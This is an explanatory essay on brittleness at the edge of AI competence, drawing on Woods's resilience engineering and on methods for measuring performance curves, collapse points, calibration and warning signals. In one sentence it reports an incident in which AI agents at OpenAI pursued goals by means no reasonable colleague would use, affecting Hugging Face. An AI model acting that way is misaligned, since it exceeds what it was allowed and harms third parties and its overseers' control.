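# Brittleness at the edge of competence in AI systems and how to detect it

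## Brittleness and the competence envelope in resilience engineering

Brittleness is the rapid loss of performance when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. A brittle system may work well for years before this happens. The term comes from engineering and the study of accidents. Researchers also use it for artificial intelligence, where a model can easily solve one problem and fail outright on a slightly harder one.

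The Texas energy system collapsed in this way in February 2021. A winter storm froze gas wells and power-station equipment just as households needed the most heat. When operators cut electricity to protect the grid, some of the cuts stopped the machinery that supplied gas to the power stations, so each shortage made the other worse. Estimates of the death toll range from about 120 to 600, and estimates of the financial losses start at $200 billion. David Woods's 2021 lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* listed the Texas collapse and the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia as examples of the same kind of failure.

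Woods, a professor at Ohio State University, helped found resilience engineering in the early 2000s after a run of NASA accidents. The field studies how people and organisations keep risky systems working when something happens that nobody planned for. Much of its material comes from aviation, nuclear power and hospitals, and Woods coined most of its terms for brittleness.

### The envelope and its boundary

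A system's competence envelope is the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, suggests that Woods adapted the term from the flight envelope in aircraft design. An aircraft flies safely only within the region bounded by its stall speed, top speed and maximum altitude. Hospitals and power grids also have envelopes, but these usually have more limits and have not been diagrammed.

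The post contrasts this picture with an older one from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who drew a single safety boundary and argued that pressure to get more work done pushes an organisation towards it. Woods sees several boundaries, with accidents possible at any of them, and thinks the same pressure also changes how the system behaves once it reaches one. An organisation that has cut its spare staff may perform as well as before on an ordinary day but much worse on a bad one.

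Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes a boundary as more a zone than a line, where a system passes from one regime of performance to another. The boundary can be crisp or blurred, static or moving, well understood or misunderstood. The people responsible for a system easily become overconfident about where its boundary lies.

Suppose an emergency department has staff and space for twenty patients. Last night it held six, and now it holds seventeen. Everyone is receiving prompt care, so the department looks as healthy as it did last night. But its capacity for manoeuvre, meaning its remaining ability to respond to coming demands, has shrunk from fourteen places to three. Last night it could have managed a road accident with ten casualties. Now the same accident would cause saturation, the state in which current demands have used up the capacity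 to respond. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing the capacity that remains with the capacity that present and coming demands will need. The comparison doesn't include present performance, so a system can have a good record and very little margin.

### Robustness, degradation, extensibility and brittleness

Woods (2015) sorts uses of the word "resilience" into four meanings. Two of these, robustness and graceful extensibility, matter most for brittleness, and both are easy to confuse with graceful degradation.

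Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers expected. Woods (2022), in *Resilience is a Verb*, associates it with "well-modeled disruptions". An emergency department with a backup generator is robust to power cuts because someone planned for them.

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance as conditions worsen. The *System Resilience* entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, defines it as the ability to move to desirable states when damaged. In an emergency department, for example, waiting times lengthen as more patients arrive, but staff still treat the sickest first. Engineers can often design systems to degrade this way. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods mentions a "gracefully degrading mode" as one form of robustness to a known threat.

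Graceful extensibility is the ability to bring in new resources or ways of working to keep performing past the boundary. After a mass-casualty event, for example, an emergency department calls in more staff, takes over space that belongs to other units and changes its arrangements with the diagnostic departments. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* distinguishes a robust system, which continues to function as intended, from an extensible one, which stretches its function to meet new needs. The staff usually have to do this stretching. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes operators who meet a completely novel failure, work out what to do as they go and then change the system so that it functions again.

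A system can degrade gracefully without adapting. A torch with a failing battery dims slowly, but its design fixed the whole course of that decline, and it never gains another source of light. An emergency department that converts a corridor into a treatment area, by contrast, has changed how it works, and its performance may even recover while demand is still rising.

Many engineers contrast brittleness with graceful degradation, while Woods contrasts it with graceful extensibility. A performance curve plots success rate against one measured kind of stress, so it can distinguish a sudden drop from a slow one. Measures such as the collapse point, the stress level at which accuracy falls below a set fraction of its unstressed value, can mark where the drop occurs. But a smooth curve is not evidence of graceful extensibility, because it does not show that the system would have found a new way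 of working.

Reliability, which Woods calls a record from the past, differs from all of these. A system can be both reliable and brittle if the conditions it has faced happened to fall inside its envelope.

### Managing the risk of saturation

Woods later proposed defining brittleness as insufficient graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. People who run a system can act on this definition before a collapse, whereas "rapid fall in performance past the boundary" describes a collapse that somebody has already seen. By Woods's definition, the emergency department with three free places is brittle tonight if it has no way of finding seven more, whether or not the road accident happens.

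This definition lets one look for brittleness in a system's reserves before the system fails. But it requires some estimate of coming demands, and nobody has one for a true surprise. Woods's answer relies on anticipation. Anaesthetists who coped well with sudden workload noticed small signs that a crunch had become more likely, and they freed up resources before it came. Those who wait for definite evidence face a much bigger problem by the time they act.

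In 2018 Woods built these ideas into a theory with ten provisional theorems, all derived from the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change continues. Every system's envelope has limits because its resources are finite, and as change continues, events will eventually fall outside those limits, however well the designers chose them. A system that cannot extend itself will then collapse. Any single unit's resources are also finite, so it cannot hold enough reserve alone and depends on neighbours that notice its trouble and are willing to give something up to help. Woods calls this willingness reciprocity.

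The second assumption matters more than it may seem to. One kind of surprise is a rare event that happens more often than expected. Hurricane Harvey brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years, and better statistics could have helped there. Woods cares more about model surprise, in which plans rest on a picture of the world that no longer fits. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines told doctors to respond aggressively to low blood oxygen, and doctors had to learn that this could be an over-response for this disease. They formed an informal network and used it to revise their practice. More data on earlier patients would not have given them the answer.

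The evidence for these ideas consists mainly of case studies, in which researchers reconstruct how people stretched a system or failed to. Such studies can show mechanisms in detail, but they are weaker support for Woods's claim that the same rules hold for "all adaptive systems at all scales", because the researchers didn't choose the cases at random and knew how each one ended.

### How adaptive systems break down

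Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, distinguish three patterns, with illustrations from urban firefighting and crisis management.

Decompensation occurs when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. It tends to have two phases. At first the system compensates for a growing disturbance, and its output stays normal. Then it can no longer compensate, and performance drops suddenly. For example, an autopilot that corrects for ice on one wing keeps the aircraft level until the controls reach their limit, and the crew may learn of the ice only then. An approaching boundary is therefore easier to detect from the amount of correction than from the output, which looks normal even when the system is working hardest.

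Groups work at cross-purposes when each does something sensible for itself that harms the whole system. Two fire crews on opposite sides of a building can drive the flames towards each other with their hoses. A hospital unit that protects its free beds can leave admitted patients waiting in the emergency department, which then has less room for the next ambulance.

Getting stuck in outdated approaches means relying on past successes after the world has changed. Woods's example is the space shuttle Columbia accident, before which NASA, under pressure to keep up production, discounted evidence that it was operating well outside its boundaries. Woods proposes revising one's models before a failure forces the revision, but organisations under pressure find this hard because they can easily explain away contrary evidence one piece at a time.

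### What the comparison with materials can and cannot do

The term "brittle" comes from materials science, where stress is the load per unit area on a material and strain is how much the material deforms in response. Mild steel stretches and bends before it breaks, but glass keeps its shape almost until it shatters, so it gives no warning.

In 1999 Stephen Bush, John Hershey and Kirby Vosburgh turned the comparison into a measure for engineered systems such as communication networks. They let performance within tolerance stand for hardness and performance beyond tolerance stand for ductility. Brittleness is then the ratio of the two:

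brittleness = performance within tolerance ÷ performance beyond tolerance

If brittleness is the success rate inside a system's limits divided by the rate outside them, a system that succeeds 95% of the time inside and 38% outside has a brittleness of 2.5. A system that succeeds 60% of the time inside and 30% outside has a brittleness of 2. The first system is more brittle, but it performs better in both conditions. The ratio measures the relative drop in performance, so anyone choosing between the two systems also needs their success rates.

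Woods and John Wreathall later drew stress-strain plots for organisations, replacing load with growing demand and strain with how far the organisation stretches. The comparison is useful for describing how performance changes with demand. It does not help with graceful extensibility, because a steel bar under load cannot add material to itself, while an organisation can bring in more resources. A laboratory can also break a hundred identical bars under one kind of load and report where they failed, but a hospital faces many kinds of load at once and has changed by the time anyone repeats the test.

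An AI model is closer to the steel bar than to the hospital in this respect, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times under a stress they control.

### Models, agents and their reserves

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, first on a very large body of text and then on examples of useful behaviour. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out extended working before it answers, so it can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

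An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It may search a set of files, run a program, read the error message and try again. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Snow causes distribution shift for a vision model trained on pictures of roads in clear weather.

Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so a surprising case does not change them. This is where the organisational theory needs the most adaptation. A nurse who meets a strange case may handle the next one better, whereas a model with fixed weights starts the next conversation as it started the last. The model can still use what it read earlier in the same conversation, an agent can save notes and consult them later, and a developer can train a new version. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) therefore goes too far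 in concluding that current systems are "fundamentally incapable of growth through experience", a limit it attributes to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network learned earlier.

Any reserve must then come from elsewhere. A reasoning model can work longer on the problem, an agent can try another tool or stop and ask for help, and the people around the system can notice that something is wrong and take over. *Harness Resilience* (2026) argues that in software engineering, an agent's practical value increasingly depends on its "harness", meaning the tools, memory, permissions and rules for switching between models that surround it. Two agents that use the same model can therefore differ in extensibility if their harnesses differ.

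Saturation applies to some AI systems better than others. An agent can run out of steps, time, money, or room in the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. An image classifier performs the same calculation in fog as on a clear day. When it fails in fog, the cause is model surprise without overload, because the patterns it learned no longer fit. Measures of remaining capacity may therefore help predict failure in a long task but not on a single unusual image.

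The patterns of breakdown also have counterparts in AI systems. Several agents working on one system can undo each other's changes. A model with fixed weights is liable to use outdated approaches unless its tools or users supply newer information. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) connects this to a warning the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine takes actions that suit its model of the world but cannot detect whether that model matches the world it is in.

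*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) recounts a minor crash that fits the description well. A lorry driver backed up slowly to gain room, expecting the shuttle bus behind to back up as well, as almost any driver would. The shuttle was driverless and had neither a rule for the situation nor the ability to reverse. Cummings writes that engineers usually respond to such gaps by collecting more examples and retraining the system. In Woods's terms, this increases robustness by widening the envelope to cover one more known disturbance, but how the system will behave at the new edge remains unknown.

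### A second meaning of "brittle"

Machine-learning researchers also call a model brittle when a trivial change to its input changes its answer. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) uses "prompt brittleness" to mean that small changes in wording substantially change a language model's output, often in ways people find unintuitive. Cummings uses the word both for failure outside a narrow set of assumptions and for failure after a small perturbation, such as the four stickers that made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

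The two phenomena can occur separately. A model may change its answer when someone rephrases an easy question, well inside the range where it usually succeeds, yet its accuracy may decline slowly as questions get harder. "Prompt sensitivity" would be a clearer name for the first behaviour. This sensitivity complicates the idea of an envelope, though. If tiny changes cause failures among easy questions, then the region of competence has holes as well as an edge, and a person's sense of which questions are alike is a poor guide to where the holes are.

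### Whether more capable models will outgrow brittleness

Woods argues that AI developers overestimate the competence of their algorithms and underestimate the anomalies, exceptions and surprises of the real world. Woods has made versions of this argument since 1987, and says the reply has always been that the next advance in AI or control theory will escape the problem. On the podcast Profound, Woods compared the current boom with that of the 1980s and described the belief that each improvement reduces the potential for surprise as a societal myth. A useful technology leads people to ask for more, faster and in more complicated settings, so overload and risk move to new places.

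Language models may be less brittle than earlier automation, which followed rules for situations its programmers had imagined, because they often do well on material unlike their training data. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) doubts that machine learning can handle the most extreme events, but concedes that these models may deal with a large class of surprises and that statistical learning theory cannot adequately explain how well they generalise. A capable agent can also write a new tool when the old ones fail, which resembles the improvisation that Woods credits to people. If agents become good at this, they will provide some of the extensibility that now comes from people.

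Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane to let AI agents respond first when a software service breaks and call a person only when they meet something genuinely new. The blog's author, a reliability engineer, expects the agents to fix many incidents but worries that they may also try to fix one they can't and make it worse. People would then arrive last, at a problem that was already too hard for the agents and now includes the effects of their attempts. The author also doesn't expect better models to be easier to predict, and cites an incident in which agents at OpenAI pursued their goals by means no reasonable colleague would use, which also affected the AI platform Hugging Face.

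A weakness of Woods's position is that it is hard to refute. A collapse counts as evidence of brittleness, and Woods explains the absence of collapse by saying that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realise but fail less often because people adapt. This may well be true of hospitals, but it is difficult to check because nobody can remove the staff and watch what happens. Researchers can test an AI model without people filling the gaps, at least on the model's own share of the work.

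Such tests need to distinguish between two kinds of improvement. A new model may handle harder problems or longer tasks before it reaches its boundary, but its performance may still drop just as steeply there. Alternatively, its performance may drop more gradually at the boundary. Optimists about capability often point to the first kind, while Woods's argument is mostly about the second.

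## Measuring how performance falls and how well failure is predicted

A performance curve can show whether a new model's boundary has moved or whether performance now declines more gradually there, but the curve's shape also depends on what experimenters average, how they score answers and how they space the axis. Any of these choices can hide a sharp drop or create a false one.

### Building a performance curve

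The experimenter picks one kind of stress, such as spelling errors, and prepares several versions of the same problems with steadily more of it. The model attempts every version several times, and the experimenter plots the success rate at each level, starting with the unaltered problems. If the problems differed between levels, a drop in success might only mean that some levels had harder problems. If two kinds of stress increased together, such as spelling errors and irrelevant sentences, the experimenter couldn't tell which caused a drop.

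Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven kinds of change to 100 school maths problems, at five levels each. A language model wrote the altered versions. For most kinds of change, a program then measured how much of the text had changed and set the level accordingly, so a version requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2. This check is worth copying, because a generator doesn't reliably make the amount of change requested. But the share of altered characters is only a rough measure of how much harder a problem has become. A paraphrase can alter most of a problem's characters and leave it as easy as before, whereas a few typing errors in a key word can make it much harder.

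Each point on the curve is an estimate and needs an error bar. For n independent problems and a success rate p, the standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that solves 80 of 100 problems has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. A fall to 75% at the next difficulty level could easily be due to chance.

Repeated attempts are necessary because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

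Repeating a problem gives less information than trying a new one. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems ten times each and gets 800 of the 1,000 answers right. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points. But if the model always solves the same 80 problems and always fails the other 20, the repeats carry no information about how it would do on other problems. The standard error is then 4 points, the same as with one attempt per problem and about three times as large as the first estimate. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating all the answers to one problem as a group.

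Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for error bars and recommends comparing two models question by question. The same method works for comparing one model at two levels of stress. Counting the problems that the model solved at level 2 but failed at level 3 is usually more sensitive than comparing its average scores, because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems.

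### The collapse point

Golsefid reduces each curve to one number, the collapse point:

collapse point = the lowest level k at which accuracy(k) < 0.80 × accuracy(0)

Here accuracy(0) is the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems. If accuracy never falls below the threshold, the model has no collapse point within the tested range.

If a model has a baseline accuracy of 95% and scores 93%, 90%, 80%, 74% and 40% at levels 1 to 5, the threshold is 0.80 × 95% = 76%, so the collapse point is level 4. With a factor of 0.90 it would be level 3, and with 0.50 it would be level 5. Golsefid calls 80% a "moderate-failure threshold" but does not derive it, so it is a convention. A company that uses a model to suggest film titles could reasonably choose a lower factor, and a hospital pharmacy a much higher one.

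The collapse point's threshold depends on each model's own baseline, so, as with the brittleness ratio of Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, anyone choosing between two models also needs their success rates. The collapse point also doesn't measure how steeply performance falls. In the example, the model "collapsed" when it slipped from 80% to 74%, but its largest drop came later, between levels 4 and 5.

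The collapse point is reported as a whole number, but noise makes it uncertain. Golsefid ran an average of about 128 tests for each kind of change at each level, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at 80% accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is slightly above the threshold at several levels, its measured accuracy could fall below the threshold by chance at any of them, and the first such fall would count as the collapse point. Experimenters can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the test questions and reporting the range of results.

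### How averages hide cliffs

Suppose a test contains ten types of task, each graded in difficulty from 1 to 10. A model solves the first type perfectly at difficulty 1 and never beyond it, the second type perfectly up to difficulty 2 and never beyond it, and so on up to the tenth. Success on each type drops from 100% to zero in one step, but the average over all ten types falls smoothly by ten points a level, from 100% at difficulty 1 to 90% at difficulty 2 and eventually 10% at difficulty 10. The average would be the same if the model's success on every type declined gradually by ten points a level.

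At difficulty 6 the average is 50%, but the model fails every task of the fifth type and succeeds at every task of the sixth. Someone who needs only one of these types won't see the gradual decline on the chart.

METR measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent's average success rate of around 50% therefore came largely from tasks it either always or never solved.

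In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a measure that can detect this. They ran each task five times and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task, so two agents with the same 50% average can have opposite scores. The GPT-5 results above would score at least two-thirds. A high score at one level of difficulty suggests that something other than the measured stress determines which tasks the agent can do.

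The same problem arises in studies of animal learning, where objections to group averages date back to the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience. Many animals go from naive to expert quickly but at different times, so the group's average rises slowly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that language models similarly acquire many separate skills as they grow, each one abruptly, and that the smooth improvement in their overall error is an average over these small jumps. The paper demonstrates this on an artificial dataset. For real language models it remains a hypothesis, and the paper notes that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

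Pooling can also produce a cliff. Golsefid's overall curve drops steeply at level 5, where the test includes questions with impossible premises, which are a different kind of problem rather than more of the same stress. Plotting a separate curve for each type of task avoids both errors, but each curve is then based on fewer problems and has wider error bars. Statistical models that estimate the difficulty of every item are a compromise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses such models to estimate how much of the variation in a benchmark's results comes from each source.

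### How all-or-nothing scoring creates cliffs

Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is right. If an answer needs n correct steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, then

probability that the whole answer is right = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

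Suppose that noise in the input lowers a model's success rate per step from 99% to 90%. This small change in skill lowers the share of ten-step problems the model answers correctly by 55 points, from 90% to 35%.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about whether large language models gain abilities suddenly. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. The dispute was about how performance changes with the size of the model rather than the stress on it, but the formula has the same effect in both cases.

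"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 family models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers stayed near zero for the small models and then rose sharply when every digit had to be right. Performance improved smoothly with size when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) were wrong. A larger test set showed that the small models had been above chance all along. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each digit right would produce a correct ten-digit answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

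Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of published tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks if the model ranked the correct option first and none otherwise.

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that users often need the whole answer to be right. An answer of 37 is little help to someone who asks for 15 + 23, even though it is close to 38. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. In many real tasks, every step has to succeed, and nobody knows beforehand how to divide the task into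 steps with predictable success rates.

Accuracy on whole answers and accuracy per step are both useful measures of brittleness. People who rely on whole answers do experience the steep fall in accuracy, and a per-step score would understate it. But the per-step score may give earlier warning, since it starts to decline while most whole answers are still right. It also helps locate the cause. If per-step accuracy declines slowly, the developer can add a check after each step or shorten the chain, whereas a sudden loss of one skill needs a different remedy.

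Later work found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave to the right option, which can vary continuously. The models still began to improve only after their error in predicting text fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the numerical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the test would not count this as a jump, though most people would call the last step one.

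*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers trained small models hundreds of times on addition with up to 35 digits, changing only the random starting conditions, and then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did poorly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, so the average over all runs rose fairly smoothly, even where performance jumped in a series with one run per size. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error.

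Some abrupt changes in performance are real, and a smooth average over training runs can hide them. Users of a released model get the result of only one run, and there may be no run that performs like the average. The evidence comes from small models and from larger ones that the researchers partly reset and retrained, because training a leading model hundreds of times would cost too much.

The formula pⁿ also assumes that steps are independent, which they rarely are. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. If a model gets every step right on 95% of problems and every step wrong on the other 5%, its success rate is 95% both per step and per whole answer, however long the answers are. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises a well-known argument that a 1% error rate per token must leave only 37% of 100-token answers correct. It proposes that most of the risk of error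 comes from a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest almost certain. If ten tokens out of 100 each had a 1% error rate and the others had almost none, about 90% of answers would be correct. Models can also notice and repair a mistake later in the same answer. The exponent should therefore count the decisions that can ruin an answer, and this number is usually hard to know.

### Axes, bins and fitted curves

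If an agent's success rate falls in a straight line from 100% on the shortest tasks to zero on 16-hour tasks, the decline is as gradual as possible on a linear axis of task length. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling of length the same width. The success rates at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours are 94%, 88%, 75%, 50% and 0%, so on that axis the curve looks almost flat at first and then falls steeply.

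Ordinary and logarithmic axes both give an accurate picture. Wei defends logarithmic axes for model size because developers enlarge models by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and adds that at least one published jump is still visible on an ordinary axis. For stress, the axis should match how demands change in use. If users tend to double the length of what they ask for, they will encounter the sharp drop that the logarithmic axis shows.

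Coarse bins, which group tasks into wide ranges of difficulty, make the position and steepness of a drop uncertain. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, gives an example from 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours and on none of two to four hours. Success could have dropped abruptly at two hours, or it could equally have declined gradually from 80 minutes and reached zero somewhere after two hours. There were too few tasks in each bin to tell which. METR had fitted a smooth curve to all the tasks and estimated that the model succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes.

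The usual smooth curve is the logistic, an S-shaped function. For a task of length t, METR's version is

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets the steepness. A fit of this kind always produces a smooth decline, even from data with a cliff, and failures far from the boundary can distort it. The function predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten the whole curve.

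METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much curve fitting can distort estimates of the task length an agent can handle. METR took the data for Claude Opus 4.6, then the best performer on its tasks, and changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered data described a better agent, the estimated task length for 50% success fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and dropped sooner on long tasks. The estimated length for 80% success nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

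METR also compared how well several ways of fitting the curve predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Giving every model the same steepness produced the best predictions. Those data therefore offer little basis for ranking models by how brittle they are, though the models may still differ in how steeply they fail.

Errors in measuring the stress, such as task length, can also make a sudden drop in performance look gradual. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Suppose an agent can complete every task up to two hours long and none that are longer. If METR recorded a 90-minute task as four hours, the agent would appear to succeed well beyond its limit, and with enough such errors the chart would show a gradual decline.

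Convincing evidence of a cliff would come from one type of task, a stress that the experimenter can set precisely, and repeated runs at closely spaced levels. Suppose accuracy is 90% at level 6 and 30% at level 7. If the experimenter adds a level halfway between them, accuracy there should be near 60% on a steady slope, but near 90% or 30% if there is a cliff. With 100 problems the standard error is at most 5 points, so these results are easy to tell apart. Continuing to halve the interval that contains the drop shows how narrow the drop is. The experimenter should then score individual steps and look at single problems, since a cliff in the average could still combine different limits that happen to lie close together. A claim about a whole way of building models, rather than one released model, also requires repeated training runs.

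### Measuring a warning signal

A performance curve shows a model's average behaviour at each level of stress, but someone using the model wants to know whether it is about to fail at the current task. A warning signal is any score meant to predict this, such as the model's stated confidence or a measure of how unusual the input is. A good signal has several properties, and a signal can have one without the others.

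Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and success rate. To measure it, researchers sort tasks into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 60 of them, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error.

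Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the share of every possible pair of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties usually counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model that succeeds on 95% of tasks and always outputs 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. A model that outputs 60% confidence on every success and 50% on every failure is poorly calibrated, but it has a perfect AUROC, and a user could catch every failure by setting a cut-off at 55%. Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties because improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other. They also reported the Brier score, the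 average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), which reflects both.

Pooling results across stress levels can inflate AUROC, just as it can smooth a performance curve. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 clean questions and 20 of 100 noisy ones, and the warning signal only detects noise. Its AUROC is about 0.88 over all 200 questions but 0.5 within each group, because it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at the same noise level. Such a signal may be enough to trigger caution when conditions worsen, but not to choose which noisy answers to trust. Researchers should therefore report discrimination within each stress level as well as overall.

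AUROC also summarises performance across every possible cut-off, but an operator has to choose one, and the share of alarms that are correct at that cut-off depends heavily on how common failures are. If 50 of 1,000 tasks fail, and a signal flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, it catches 40 failures, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

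This signal is still useful. Checking the 135 tasks it flags finds 40 failures, while checking 135 tasks at random would find about seven. Only about 1.2% of the 865 tasks without an alarm fail, compared with 5% of all tasks. But people who find that seven alarms in ten are false may start to ignore them. "False alarm rate" can mean either the 10% of successes that the signal flags or the 70% of alarms that are false, so a report of a warning signal should give both figures.

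If only 5 of the 1,000 tasks failed, the same signal would raise 4 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If 200 failed, it would raise 160 true alarms and 80 false ones. An alarm is least likely to be correct when the system is working well within its limits and becomes more likely to be correct as the system approaches them, provided the signal still works there. It may not, because the conditions that make a model's answers worse can also make its confidence estimates less accurate.

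Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the failure it predicts, measured in seconds or in steps of a task. The lead time needed depends on the response. A program can block a dangerous command in a fraction of a second, but an engineer who has to read what an agent has done so far may need ten minutes. An evaluation should therefore report the share of failures that the alarm predicted early enough for the intended response. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after each task. Such a score can stop someone from relying on a bad result, but it comes too late to prevent an agent from deleting the wrong file during the task.

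Checking during the task gives more lead time but also more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor checks an agent after each of 100 steps and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the false alarms are independent, the monitor will raise at least one in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the tasks that were going well. Requiring three alarms in a row before anyone intervenes would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but it would delay each true warning by at least two steps.

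## Performance on corrupted, reworded and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers got some of their first detailed performance curves for neural networks from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Experimenters can blur a photograph by any amount they choose and still know its correct category.

### Corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of how well classifiers handle corrupted images. It contains photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corrupted pictures, because the test was meant to measure performance on corruptions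 a classifier hasn't been trained on.

The main score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early neural network:

corruption error = sum of error rates at levels 1 to 5 ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

This sum discards the shape of the curve. A classifier with error rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% at the five levels gets the same score as one with 20%, 20%, 20%, 60% and 80%, though only the second gets worse abruptly.

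A second score subtracts each classifier's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones, so it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and its corruption error was 77% of AlexNet's. But its second score was 105% of AlexNet's, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. Better designs had raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images without narrowing the gap between them. Some larger networks did narrow it, and ResNeXt-101 scored 80%.

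Results at each corruption level show more about how accuracy declines. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, holds up at first, then visibly declines from level 3 under one kind of noise and from level 4 under another. *SwordBench* omits level 5 from its main tests because the corruption often hides the object. A failure at that level reflects missing information more than a weakness of the classifier.

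ImageNet-C has also become less of a test of unfamiliar inputs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained on pictures from the web have already seen plenty of blur, noise and compression. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as a mosaic that replaces each tile of a photograph with another picture of similar colour, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or outperformed the best people, which suggests that familiarity with the distortions isn't the only reason modern models can handle a wide range of inputs.

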